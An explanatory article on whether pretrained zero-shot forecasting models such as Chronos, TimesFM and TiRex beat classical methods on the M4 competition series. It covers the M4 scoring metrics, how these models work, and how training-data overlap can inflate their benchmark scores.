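# Do Pretrained Zero-Shot Forecasting Models Beat Classical Baselines on the M4 Competition Data?

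## What is the M4 data, and what counts as beating a classical method on it?

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a country's yearly population or a shop's monthly sales. Forecasting a series means predicting its next values from the earlier ones. Statisticians traditionally do this by fitting a small model to each series separately. In the past few years, technology companies have released foundation models as an alternative, including Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos. These are large neural networks that their makers pretrain on many time series and that users can then apply to new ones. A forecast is zero-shot if the model was not trained or tuned on that series or on the dataset that contains it. The makers of these models say that their zero-shot forecasts match or beat those of fitted methods. A standard dataset for testing this claim comes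 from M4, a forecasting competition held in 2018.

### The competition and its series

M4 was the fourth in a series of forecasting competitions that the researcher Spyros Makridakis and colleagues began in 1982. The University of Nicosia organised it with the support of the National Technical University of Athens. It ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, and the organisers released the true values on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, count 248 contestants from 46 countries, of whom 49 teams submitted valid forecasts. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) compares 61 methods, including the organisers' benchmarks.

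The M4 data are 100,000 real time series. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020) report in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* that the organisers drew them at random from a database of 900,000. About 88,000 are microeconomic, financial, macroeconomic or industrial, and most of the rest are demographic. All values are positive. Entrants received each series as a list of numbers with a label for its subject area but no dates. Smyl (2020) points out in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* that methods therefore could not use calendar information, such as which values in a monthly series were for December.

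The forecast origin is the point in time from which a method makes its forecast, the context is the past observations it receives, and the horizon is the number of future steps it must predict. The M4 organisers fixed one origin per series. They held back the last few observations as the official test period and gave entrants everything before them. The table takes its series counts and lengths from *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) and its minimum histories and seasonal periods from Agathangelou and colleagues. The histories exclude the test period.

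| Frequency | Series | Horizon | Shortest history | Mean history | Seasonal period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 | 13 | 31 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 | 16 | 92 | 4 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 18 | 42 | 216 | 12 |
| Weekly | 359 | 13 | 80 | 1,022 | 1 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 14 | 93 | 2,357 | 1 |
| Hourly | 414 | 48 | 700 | 854 | 24 |

Each series counts equally in the overall score, so the monthly series account for almost half of it and the hourly series for almost none. Many of the series are short. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports a median of 202 observations for the monthly series, about 17 years, but a quarter of them have 82 or fewer. M4 series also appear in newer tests, including some of the 97 forecasting tasks in *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a public benchmark.

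### How the classical methods forecast

This invented yearly series illustrates the arithmetic: 100, 110, 105, 115, 120, 130, 135, 140. A method receives the first six values and must forecast the last two.

Seasonal naive repeats the last full cycle. Its forecast for next January is the value of last January.

Naive2 is M4's reference forecast. It removes the seasonal pattern from a series, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. For example, if Decembers usually run 20% above a series' normal level and Januaries 10% below, and the series ends in December at 120, the adjusted last value is 100 and the January forecast is 90. The M4 benchmarks make this adjustment only where a test of the series' correlation with its own past finds seasonality. Yearly series have no seasonality, so Naive2 forecasts 130 for both years of the invented series.

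Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series, $\ell_t$, and moves it part of the way towards each new value $y_t$:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

The smoothing parameter $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A high value makes the estimate follow recent observations closely, and a low one spreads the weight over more of the past. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 100, the level of the invented series moves through 105, 105, 110 and 115 to 122.5. Simple exponential smoothing uses that last level as the forecast for every future step, so its forecasts for a rising series are too low. Holt's version also tracks a slope $b_t$ and forecasts $\ell_t + h\,b_t$ for $h$ steps ahead. This tends to overshoot at longer horizons, so the damped version gradually flattens the forecast. Further versions add seasonal terms. The family is called ETS, for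 error, trend and season, and a program called AutoETS picks a member for each series using a criterion that favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

ARIMA models are regressions of a series on its own past. If the series drifts, the method first replaces the values with their changes, then predicts the next change from recent changes and recent forecast errors. In a simple ARIMA model, each change equals some fraction of the one before. The last change in the invented series is 10, so with a fraction of 0.2 (picked for easy arithmetic, not estimated), the next two predicted changes are 2 and 0.4, and the forecasts are 132 and 132.4. AutoARIMA automatically chooses how many past changes and errors to use, whether to replace values with changes, and whether to add seasonal terms.

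The Theta method won M3, the competition before M4. It removes seasonality and splits the rest into two lines. One is a straight trend line through the whole history, and the other exaggerates the ups and downs around that trend. Theta extends the first, forecasts the second with simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonal pattern. The result is close to simple exponential smoothing with half of the long-run slope added.

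A combination averages the forecasts of several methods. M4's own benchmark, Comb, is the plain average of simple, Holt and damped exponential smoothing. Averaging helps when methods err in opposite directions. For example, if one method forecasts 125 and another 141 for a year whose actual value is 135, their average of 133 misses by only 2. When both err in the same direction, the average's error falls between theirs. Either way, averaging gives some protection to a user who does not know in advance which method suits a series.

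### Scoring a forecast

M4 used two error measures and then merged them. Write $y_{T+h}$ for the true value $h$ steps after the origin $T$, $\hat y_{T+h}$ for the forecast and $H$ for the horizon. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{200}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{|y_{T+h}-\hat y_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat y_{T+h}|}$$

sMAPE expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the true value and the forecast. For Naive2 on the invented series, the two terms are $200 \times 5/265 = 3.77$ and $200 \times 10/270 = 7.41$, which average 5.59. Despite the "symmetric" in its name, sMAPE is slightly larger for a forecast that is too low than for one that is too high by the same amount. If the true value is 135, a forecast of 130 gives 3.77 and a forecast of 140 gives 3.64, because the higher forecast enlarges the denominator.

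The mean absolute scaled error divides by the past behaviour of the series instead:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{A}{q}, \qquad q = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}$$

Here $A$ is the average absolute error of the forecasts over the horizon, $m$ is the seasonal period in the table above, and the denominator $q$ is the average error a seasonal naive rule would have made within the history. For the invented series, with $m = 1$, the successive changes have sizes 10, 5, 10, 5 and 10, so the denominator is 8. Naive2's average error over the two test years is 7.5, so its MASE is 0.94. Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed MASE in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, partly because other measures become infinite or undefined on ordinary data. MASE is less reliable with short histories. Two years of monthly data leave only twelve differences for the denominator, and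 Ebrahim and colleagues found in simulations that its size then varies a good deal by chance.

The overall weighted average puts both measures on one scale:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

Naive2 scores exactly 1, and lower is better. An OWA of 0.90 means errors about 10% smaller than Naive2's. In the competition the averaging over series comes first and the division after it. For the single invented series the results are:

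| Method | Forecasts | sMAPE | MASE | OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive2 | 130, 130 | 5.59 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 122.5, 122.5 | 11.52 | 1.88 | 2.03 |
| ARIMA | 132, 132.4 | 3.91 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average of the last two | 127.25, 127.45 | 7.65 | 1.27 | 1.36 |

On a single series, a respectable method can have twice the error of Naive2, and an average of several forecasts can be less accurate than one of them. Such reversals are common, which is why the competition needed so many series.

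### The results of 2018

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with an OWA of 0.821, using a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. For each series, smoothing equations like the one above estimate the current level and the seasonal factors. Smyl divides the recent values by these estimates, so that every series fluctuates around 1 regardless of its original size, and takes logarithms. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and retains information from earlier steps, then forecasts the future values. Multiplying by the level and the seasonal factors converts the output back to the original units. Training adjusts the smoothing parameters of each series together with the network's weights, which many series share. The final forecast averages many such runs.

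FFORMA (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) came second, with an OWA of 0.838. It computes features of each series, such as the strength of its trend and seasonality, and a set of decision trees converts them into weights for nine simpler methods, including naive rules, exponential smoothing and ARIMA. The trees are trained directly to minimize the error of the weighted forecast. Ankile and Krange put FFORMA's OWA 14% below that of a simple average of the same nine methods, so learning the weights made the combination considerably more accurate.

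A weighted combination of statistical methods by Pawlikowski and colleagues came third, with an OWA of 0.841. The best entry that used neither combination nor machine learning, by Legaki and Koutsouri, came eighth with 0.861. It ranked that high largely because of the yearly series, where it scored 0.788 against the winner's 0.778. On the monthly series it scored 0.905 against 0.836. Agathangelou and colleagues report that the winner's OWA was 8.6% lower than that of the Comb benchmark, which implies an OWA of about 0.898 for Comb. They count only 17 methods that improved on the organisers' benchmarks.

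The organisers drew two lessons in their first results paper, *The M4 Competition* (2018). The first was that combining methods improves accuracy, since 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical approaches. Elaborate weights were not essential, as the sixth-placed entry took the median of four statistical methods and still finished 5.6% ahead of Comb. The second lesson was that machine learning on its own does badly. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2, scoring 0.915 and ranking 23rd.

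The second lesson held only until 2019, when Oreshkin and colleagues presented N-BEATS, a neural network with no statistical component that reached an OWA of 0.795 on the same test period, better than the winner. They had the advantage over the 2018 entrants that the true values were already public, although they tuned the network on a separate part of the histories. The lesson about combining still held, because N-BEATS takes the median of 180 separately trained networks. N-BEATS, Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA were all trained on large numbers of M4 series at once, so none of them is zero-shot. A foundation model compared with these methods is competing against systems built for this dataset, whereas Theta or AutoARIMA learns only from the one series it is forecasting.

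### Four levels of beating

"Better than classical methods on M4" can therefore mean a win over Naive2, over one statistical method, over a combination, or over the competition's best entries. Ebrahim and colleagues scored all four kinds of opponent on the official test period of the same 1,000 monthly series, each with at least 120 past observations:

| Opponent | Method | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rules | Seasonal naive | 1.161 |
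| | Naive2 | 1.000 |
| One statistical method | Theta | 0.926 |
| | AutoETS | 0.900 |
| | AutoARIMA | 0.891 |
| Combination | Comb | 0.911 |
| | Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.868 |
| Best M4 entries | Pawlikowski and colleagues | 0.849 |
| | Smyl | 0.848 |
| | Jaganathan and Prakash | 0.841 |
| | FFORMA | 0.831 |

A model with an OWA of 0.895 on these series would beat Naive2, Theta, AutoETS and the competition's official benchmark, but it would lose to AutoARIMA, to a plain average of three standard methods and to every leading entry. Seasonal naive is even easier to beat because it does much worse than Naive2.

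The levels also overlap. Comb averages three versions of exponential smoothing, and AutoARIMA alone outperforms it here, so a claim to have beaten "a combination" should name the methods combined. Small leads at every level should be treated with caution, because the M4 entries' scores on this sample differ by up to 0.03 from their published scores on all 48,000 monthly series. FFORMA, which finished second to Smyl in the competition, scores better than Smyl on this sample.

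## How do Chronos and TimesFM forecast a series they were never fitted to?

Exponential smoothing has a handful of parameters, which a program estimates afresh for every series. Chronos and TimesFM have millions, which their makers set once by training on other series. To forecast a new series, the model takes it as input and computes the forecast without changing any parameters. AutoGluon's *Forecasting with Chronos-2*, a guide to a forecasting library that includes the model, notes that it resembles ETS and ARIMA in that all the computing for a series happens when the user asks for a forecast. But ETS chooses among formulas that statisticians wrote down, whereas a foundation model uses whatever rule predicted well across its training series.

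### Chronos: values as words

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, applied this method to numbers. They used T5, an existing language model design, and changed only the size of its vocabulary, so they had to turn each time series into tokens. The last five known values of the invented yearly series, 110, 105, 115, 120 and 130, show how this works.

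The first step is scaling. Chronos divides each value by the mean absolute value of the context, where $C$ is the number of values:

$$s = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}|x_i| = \frac{580}{5} = 116$$

The scaled values are 0.948, 0.905, 0.991, 1.034 and 1.121. A series in the millions and a series in single digits both end up near 1.

In the second step, Chronos rounds each scaled value to the nearest of 4,094 bin centres, evenly spaced from −15 to 15, and replaces it with that bin's number. The centres are 30/4,093 = 0.0073 apart, which is 0.85 in the original units of this series. Counting from 1 at the bottom, the five values become bins 2177, 2171, 2183, 2189 and 2200. Rounding loses some precision, so bin 2200 converts back to 129.66 instead of 130. Two special tokens, one for padding and missing values and one for the end of the series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096.

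T5 then uses the five tokens to assign every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. T5 is a transformer, a network whose layers repeatedly update each token's representation with information from other tokens. The network calculates from the tokens themselves how much weight each one gets. In a monthly series, for instance, the value from twelve months earlier can receive a large weight.

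In the last step, sampling, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and repeats the process until it reaches the horizon. This gives one possible future path, and the program generates several. Suppose five of them begin with bins 2196, 2203, 2206, 2208 and 2215 (invented draws). Multiplying the bin centres by 116 gives 126.3, 132.2, 134.8, 136.5 and 142.4. The forecast for the first year is their median, 134.8. Each path continues from its own first draw, and the forecast for the second year is the median of the second-year values. Ansari and colleagues used 20 paths per series in their tests.

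The model is trained to give the correct bin a high probability. Its loss for each value is $-\log p$, where $p$ is that probability. The loss ignores the distance between bins, so if the correct bin is 2200, probability placed on bin 2201 is penalized as much as probability placed on bin 4000. The model must learn from the data that neighbouring bins stand for similar values, and it does, since its predicted probabilities cluster on adjacent bins. Knowledge of language plays no part, since the forecasts were no better when Ansari and colleagues started from T5's text-trained parameters instead of random ones.

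Binning limits the range and precision of Chronos's forecasts. Chronos cannot forecast a value more than 15 times the mean absolute value of the context, though few series grow that fast within an M4 horizon. The limit on precision matters more in practice. For a series that hovers around 10,000, the bins are about 73 apart, so monthly changes of 20 or 30 can disappear. M4 series are also all positive, so they use only the upper half of the bins.

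The original Chronos models have 20, 46, 200 or 710 million parameters, and the larger ones forecast more accurately. All four use at most the last 512 values of a series.

### TimesFM: values in patches

TimesFM works on the numbers themselves, in blocks of consecutive values called patches, instead of using a vocabulary. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design, and Google has kept its main features since. The figures below are for the current 330-million-parameter version, which Jain and Sen announced in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026.

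TimesFM-3 first normalises the series by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The five values above have a mean of 116 and a standard deviation of 8.6, so they become −0.70, −1.28, −0.12, 0.47 and 1.63. These span almost three units, whereas Chronos's scaling put the same values between 0.91 and 1.12, so small movements are now easier to see in a series with a high level. Ebrahim and colleagues report that TimesFM-3 also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series, but the example omits this step.

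The model next cuts the series into patches of 32 values. The five-value series fills only part of one patch, so the software puts 27 zeros in front of it and marks them as padding to ignore. A monthly M4 series of median length has 202 values. The latest 192 fill six patches, and the ten oldest go into a seventh with 22 zeros.

A small network then converts each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers, called an embedding, which plays the same role as a token in Chronos. TimesFM-3 processes the 202-month series as seven tokens, while the original Chronos uses 202.

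The tokens pass through 20 transformer layers. Some layers combine information across time, with each patch using only itself and earlier patches. Others combine information across related series, such as the sales of several products, and have nothing to combine when the model forecasts a single series. To forecast, the model appends blank tokens for the future and fills them all in at once, in output patches of 64 values. The longest M4 horizon is 48 steps, so one output patch is long enough for any M4 forecast.

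For each future step, the model gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The outcome should fall below the 10th percentile one time in ten. The middle quantile, the median, is the point forecast. The model then reverses the normalisation. If the median for the next year were 2.2 (again an invented figure), the forecast would be 116 + 2.2 × 8.6 = 134.9.

The first TimesFM worked in rounds, predicting one output patch, adding it to the context and predicting the next. To forecast 256 steps, it needs two rounds with 128-value output patches, or eight with 32-value patches. Fewer rounds leave less room for early errors to feed into later forecasts. When Das and colleagues tested forecasts of 512 steps, accuracy improved steadily as the output patch grew from 8 to 128 values. But long output patches are hard to train on short series, including many monthly and yearly ones.

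### Later versions and TiRex

| Model | Released | Parameters (millions) | Input | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 2024 | 20–710 | Single values | Sampled paths |
| TimesFM | 2024 | 200 | Patches of 32 | One value per step, in patches of 128 |
| Chronos-Bolt | November 2024 | 9–205 | Patches | Quantiles |
| TiRex | May 2025 | 35 | Patches of 32 | 9 quantiles, in patches of 32 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | September 2025 | 200 | Patches of 32 | Quantiles, in patches of 128 |
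| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 120 | Patches | 21 quantiles |
| TimesFM-3 | August 2026 | 330 | Patches of 32 | 9 quantiles, in patches of 64 |

The two model families have become more alike. Amazon released Chronos-Bolt on 26 November 2024, according to the project's change log, *chronos forecasting*. It keeps the T5 network but, instead of using bins and sampling, takes patches as input and directly predicts the quantiles of many future steps. According to Amazon's documentation page *Chronos-Bolt (Base)*, it runs at up to 250 times the speed of an original Chronos model of the same size. The 205-million-parameter version is also more accurate than the original 710-million-parameter model.

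*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) also changed the scaling. The model standardises a series, much as TimesFM does, and then applies the inverse hyperbolic sine, which barely alters small values (0.5 becomes 0.48) but compresses large ones (10 becomes 3.0), so a single extreme observation has less influence. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters, according to TS-Arena, a public leaderboard for forecasting models. It can forecast about 300 series a second on a mid-range graphics processor, so all of M4 would take less than six minutes.

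Chronos-2 can also share information among the series that a user submits together. Its developers expect this to help most when histories are short, as many in M4 are. The forecast is still zero-shot because no parameters change. But grouping M4 series this way gives the model more information than Theta or AutoARIMA receives, so in fairness, anyone reporting its score should mention the grouping.

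TimesFM-2.5 has 200 million parameters, down from 500 million in TimesFM-2.0. It handles one series at a time and, like the first TimesFM, produces long forecasts patch by patch. A version for Apple devices, *TimesFM 2.5 200M CoreAI*, returns 128 steps at once, enough to cover the forecast horizon of any M4 series.

TiRex comes from the Austrian company NXAI and Johannes Kepler University Linz. *TiRex* (Auer, Podest and colleagues, 2025) replaces the transformer with xLSTM, a recurrent network like the one in Smyl's winning M4 entry. For long forecasts, the model treats future patches as missing data and carries its memory forward through them. To prepare it for this, the developers hide runs of consecutive patches during training, a method called contiguous patch masking. TimesFM-3 uses a masking method of the same name. A successor, *TiRex-2* (2026), extends the approach to several related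 series.

Training a model to predict quantiles requires a loss that penalises errors in the two directions differently. For a quantile level $q$, true value $y$ and forecast $\hat y$, TiRex uses

$$L_q = \begin{cases} q\,(y-\hat y) & \text{if } \hat y \le y \\ (1-q)\,(\hat y-y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and a true value of 135, a forecast of 125 gives a loss of 9 and a forecast of 145 gives a loss of only 1. This imbalance pushes the 90th percentile forecast upwards until outcomes exceed it about one time in ten. With $q = 0.5$ the loss is half the absolute error, so the median minimises expected absolute error, the quantity in the numerator of MASE. The first TimesFM was trained on squared error, which favours the mean, so its training matched M4's scoring less well.

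### What the models train on

Public time series are much scarcer than text, and each developer has augmented its training data. Ansari and colleagues trained the original Chronos on 28 datasets with about 890,000 series and 84 billion observations, covering subjects such as energy, transport and weather. They scaled the series and created ten million training examples from them, most of which were weighted averages of two or three series from different sources.

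The training data for Chronos includes a million synthetic series. To make each one, a generator picks up to five components at random from a set that includes straight trends, smooth wandering and repeating cycles, adds or multiplies them, and draws a random curve with the resulting properties. Accuracy was best when about 10% of the training data was synthetic. A version trained only on synthetic series still outperformed several of the methods in the paper's comparison, so a model can learn a good deal about forecasting without real data.

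Das and colleagues trained the first TimesFM mainly on web traffic. They used roughly 300 billion hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of visits to Wikipedia pages, along with Google search volumes for about 22,000 queries and smaller public datasets, including M4. Only about 1% of the Wikipedia observations are monthly, so they sampled equally from hourly (or finer), daily, weekly and monthly data during training.

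One in five of TimesFM's training examples was synthetic, made by summing trends, steps, cycles and random processes from the same family as ARIMA. When Das and colleagues left these out, accuracy fell on a collection with many quarterly, yearly and ten-minute series but hardly changed on hourly electricity data. The synthetic series thus filled in for frequencies that web traffic covers poorly, including the quarterly and yearly series that make up 47% of M4.

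The training corpus for TimesFM-3 contains more than a trillion observations. Google Research's documentation page, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists Wikipedia visits up to November 2023, search volumes up to the end of 2022, synthetic series and most of a training collection that accompanies GIFT-Eval. TiRex's training data combines the Chronos datasets with synthetic series and part of the GIFT-Eval collection. Auer and colleagues also distort many of the examples, for instance by adding regular spikes or cutting off values above a random ceiling.

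### Short histories and unknown seasons

M4 is an awkward fit for patches of 32. The table shows how many patches a history occupies, counting partly filled ones.

| Frequency | Patches, shortest history | Patches, mean history |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly | 1 | 3 |
| Monthly | 2 | 7 |
| Weekly | 3 | 32 |
| Daily | 3 | 74 |
| Hourly | 22 | 27 |

An average yearly series has 31 values, too few to fill one patch, so the transformer receives only one token of history. A transformer's main strength is comparing one part of its input with another, which it cannot do with a single token. The network that embeds the patch must therefore capture the trend and the latest movements by itself. The original Chronos avoids this problem because it turns the same series into 31 tokens.

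However, the patch models are also trained on short inputs. During training, the first version of TimesFM made a forecast after each patch. Das and colleagues also hid a random number of values at the start of each series. Hiding four, for example, left 28 values for the first forecast and 60 for the second. The model was therefore trained on every context length from 1 to 512. For monthly and less frequent data, they capped the training context at 64 values, or two patches. A typical M4 monthly history is about three times as long as that cap.

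The pretrained models are also at a disadvantage on seasonality because they are not told the seasonal period. A user who runs AutoETS or AutoARIMA on monthly data normally tells the program that the period is 12. Ebrahim and colleagues did so in their comparison, reasoning that an analyst usually knows that data are monthly, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw values. Chronos likewise receives no dates or frequency. Chronos-2 attaches a time index to each value, but the index gives only the value's position in the sequence, so it is the same for monthly and hourly data.

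A foundation model must therefore infer the cycle from the values, and patches complicate this. A patch of 32 months covers two years and eight months, so if one patch begins in January, the next begins in September, the third in May, and the fourth in January again. December falls in a different place in each of the first three. Quarterly data line up better, since 32 quarters are exactly eight years.

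The models can still find cycles without help. Ansari and colleagues gave Chronos artificial series with up to three overlapping cycles, and it continued them accurately. Those series had no noise, and cycles are harder to find in a short economic series. A monthly M4 series with the minimum history of 42 values contains only three and a half yearly cycles.

On the 4,586 weekly and daily series, foundation models may have the advantage. M4 sets the period of these series to 1, so a statistical method with that setting cannot represent a weekly pattern in daily data, while a foundation model can still pick one up from the values.

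## Had the models already seen the M4 series in training?

A zero-shot forecast requires a model that was not trained on the series or its dataset, and this condition is hard to meet with M4. The organisers published the values that entrants had to forecast years before the first Chronos or TimesFM model was released, and developers who need many real series for training have few public collections as large as M4.

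### Three kinds of overlap

In the invented yearly series, a method receives six values and must forecast the last two, 135 and 140. Training data can overlap with this test in three ways.

The most serious case is training on the test values. A model trained on all eight values could in principle reproduce 135 and 140 when given the first six, in which case its score would measure memorization instead of forecasting skill.

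Developers can prevent this by cutting the last two values from the training data, but the model may still train on the history, the first six values. This gives it practice at predicting this series. If it also trains on the histories of thousands of other M4 series, it learns what is typical of the dataset, such as how long growth tends to last in yearly economic data.

Training data can also contain other series that moved with the series being forecast. Suppose that series counts hotel guests in one country, and the training data include guests in a neighbouring country up to the final year. If tourism in the two countries rises and falls together, the model has trained on something close to the answer. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) calls this indirect leakage, and uses "direct leakage" for the reuse of the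 same data in training and testing.

### The record for each model

Meyer and colleagues examined 22 foundation models published up to January 2026 and identified 401 datasets that the developers had used. For each model, they noted whether a dataset was used only for pretraining, for both training and testing with a split in time, or only for zero-shot testing. M4 had appeared in at least one model's training data, as had all but about 6% of the datasets (some two dozen). Of the 16 models in their dataset-by-dataset record, eight used monthly M4 series, and six of those eight trained on them.

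In the table below, the Chronos row is based on Ansari and colleagues, the TimesFM-3 row on Ebrahim and colleagues' summary of Google's documentation, and the other rows on Meyer and colleagues. Moirai (from Salesforce), MOMENT, Time-MoE and TTM (from IBM) are other foundation models.

| Model | Monthly, weekly, daily and hourly series | Quarterly and yearly series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos (original) | Training on histories, without the test period | Zero-shot tests only |
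| TimesFM (first version) | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Moirai | Training and testing, with a split in time | Pretraining |
| Time-MoE | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| MOMENT | Pretraining on daily and hourly, zero-shot tests on monthly | Zero-shot tests only |
| TTM | No recorded use | No recorded use |
| TimesFM-3 | Not among the listed sources | Not among the listed sources |

The original Chronos trained on 53,000 of the 100,000 M4 series: the monthly, weekly, daily and hourly ones. Ansari and colleagues removed M4's official test period from each series before training. The model's scores at these four frequencies are still not zero-shot, because it trained on earlier values of the same series. Its quarterly and yearly scores are zero-shot if each frequency is a separate dataset, as Ansari and colleagues treat it, but not if M4 is a single dataset.

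M4 is labeled "pretraining" data for the first TimesFM, which does not show whether the developers excluded the test period. Either way, the model's M4 scores are not zero-shot.

Google later changed its policy on M4, and TimesFM-3 should not have trained on it. The model uses GIFT-Eval's training collection, which was built to have no overlap with GIFT-Eval's test datasets, and those include M4 series. M4 is also absent from the model's other listed sources. Google appears to have followed the same policy for TimesFM-2.5. But Ebrahim and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot inspect the TimesFM-3 corpus, so the exclusion rests on Google's own description.

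Even an accurate list of datasets may not reveal an overlap, because archives rename, rescale and resample each other's data. Meyer and colleagues found one electricity dataset under three names, and another that was a copy of Australian demand figures divided by 1,000. The economic statistics behind M4's undated series could likewise be in a training corpus under their original names, where a search for "M4" would not find them.

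### How much does overlap help?

*GIFT-Eval*, which comes from the team that develops Moirai, measured the effect by retraining Moirai on a corpus without the overlapping data. The original version usually did better on the affected datasets. Meyer and colleagues put the overlap at only 0.1% of the test collection and averaged the percentage errors from these results. At short horizons, the average error was about 88% for the retrained version and 80% for the original. This gap of 8 percentage points grew to 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. It also grew with model size, from 4 points for the smallest Moirai to 34 for the largest. M4 forecasts cover at most 48 steps, so the short-horizon figure is probably the closest guide.

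These averages are rough. They cover only a few traffic datasets, recorded hourly or more often. A third of the 29-point gap comes from a single result, in which the largest model's error was 169% in the clean version and 49% in the original. Twelve figures for one dataset also reappear under another, shifted by one horizon, which looks like a copying error. More fundamentally, the two versions of Moirai were trained on different corpora, so other differences between the corpora could account for part of the gap.

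The two accounts of the experiment also differ on which data overlapped. Meyer and colleagues describe exposure to test data, but *GIFT-Eval* attributes the gain to leakage from the datasets' training portions, meaning their earlier histories. If *GIFT-Eval* is right, training on these histories can lower a model's error on the test period even when the training data doesn't include the test values.

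A second comparison comes from a benchmark whose creators unintentionally tested TimesFM, TTM and a third model on three datasets from those models' own training. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the contaminated models beat the best uncontaminated ones by 47% to 184% in squared error there, while the best foundation model led by only 0.3% to 14% on the other datasets. (No error can be 184% lower than another, so the larger figures must mean that the rivals' errors were that much higher.)

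Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect. They tested Chronos on records from US rain gauges in its training files and on records for the same years from nearby gauges that are not in the files. The first set has the most serious kind of overlap, because the files contain the very days Chronos had to forecast. Chronos did slightly worse on that set, but rainfall at those gauges is harder to predict. Five versions of three other models, whose published corpora do not list those gauges, also did worse on them. After adjusting for the difficulty, Yang and colleagues put the upper limit on any advantage from the overlap at 5% to 6% of Chronos's training loss.

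The rainfall study has limits too. It could reliably have detected only an advantage of 11.5% or more. Its result also can't be expressed in MASE, because about 73% of the days were dry and Chronos's median forecast was nearly always zero. Rainfall also behaves very differently from M4's economic series.

A second experiment suggests why the advantage was so small. Yang and colleagues trained six models further on new rainfall records in which some 576-day stretches were repeated. They counted how many exposures a model needed before its predictions for a repeated stretch improved measurably more than its predictions for stretches outside the training data. The 46-million-parameter Chronos needed about 20, and the largest Chronos and the first TimesFM needed 8 to 10. Chronos's original training had included each day of its rain records only about once, apart from blends with other series.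 The experiment probably makes memorisation easier than real pretraining does, because the repeated stretches made up 19% of the data and came at the end of training.

Moirai showed no memorisation even after 320 exposures, but Yang and colleagues could run this test only on the small model because the large one did not train stably. The result is compatible with the large gap in the retraining experiment, because the small model had the smallest gap there, 4 points.

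### Memorised global patterns

Meyer and colleagues argue that a model can gain an unfair advantage even if it never trained on any series from the test dataset. A pandemic or financial crisis affects many series at once and leaves a similar shape in each. A model trained on Germany's DAX stock index through the crash of early 2020 has learned that shape. When it forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks, it can reproduce a crash that no forecaster could have predicted from earlier prices. The forecast looks skillful only because the model trained on data recorded after the forecast origin.

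The test of this idea used a small transformer, trained ten times with other countries' stock indices from the overlapping period and ten times without them. Only 1,600 of about 206,000 training values came from that period. Including them reduced the average error on the S&P 500 from 217 to 190, or about 12%, for the part of 2020 that the training data covered. After the overlap ended, the two versions did about equally well on average (109 and 108). These averages fit the argument, but the runs varied widely, from 5% worse to 37% better within the overlapping period.

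All M4 values date from 2018 or earlier, and the foundation models were trained on real data that extend well past the forecast origins of many M4 series. TimesFM-3's web data probably cover some of the same years as M4, so excluding the M4 series does not remove the advantage of having trained on later data. A recession would affect thousands of M4's economic series, and a model that had memorised the shape of that recession might predict the downturn in a series whose test period begins just before it.

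But Chronos and TimesFM receive no dates, so they would have to identify the time period from the values alone. That is easier with hundreds of daily prices from two stock markets that move almost in step than with the 31 values of an average yearly series. The effect on M4 is therefore likely to be smaller than in the stock market example, but Meyer and colleagues describe the size of the effect in general as largely unknown.

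### Is it enough to hold out the test period?

Developers can reasonably defend training a model on M4 histories. Holding out the test period prevents the model from copying the answers, and statistical methods are also fitted to the history of each series. On this view, AutoETS could also learn anything that Chronos learned from M4.

The defence holds only when each series is considered separately. AutoETS fits each monthly series using only that series, whereas Chronos trained on the histories of 48,000 monthly series and could learn patterns they share. Smyl's hybrid and FFORMA had the same advantage in 2018. Chronos's monthly score is therefore best compared with theirs, and it is weak evidence of how well the model would forecast an unfamiliar dataset.

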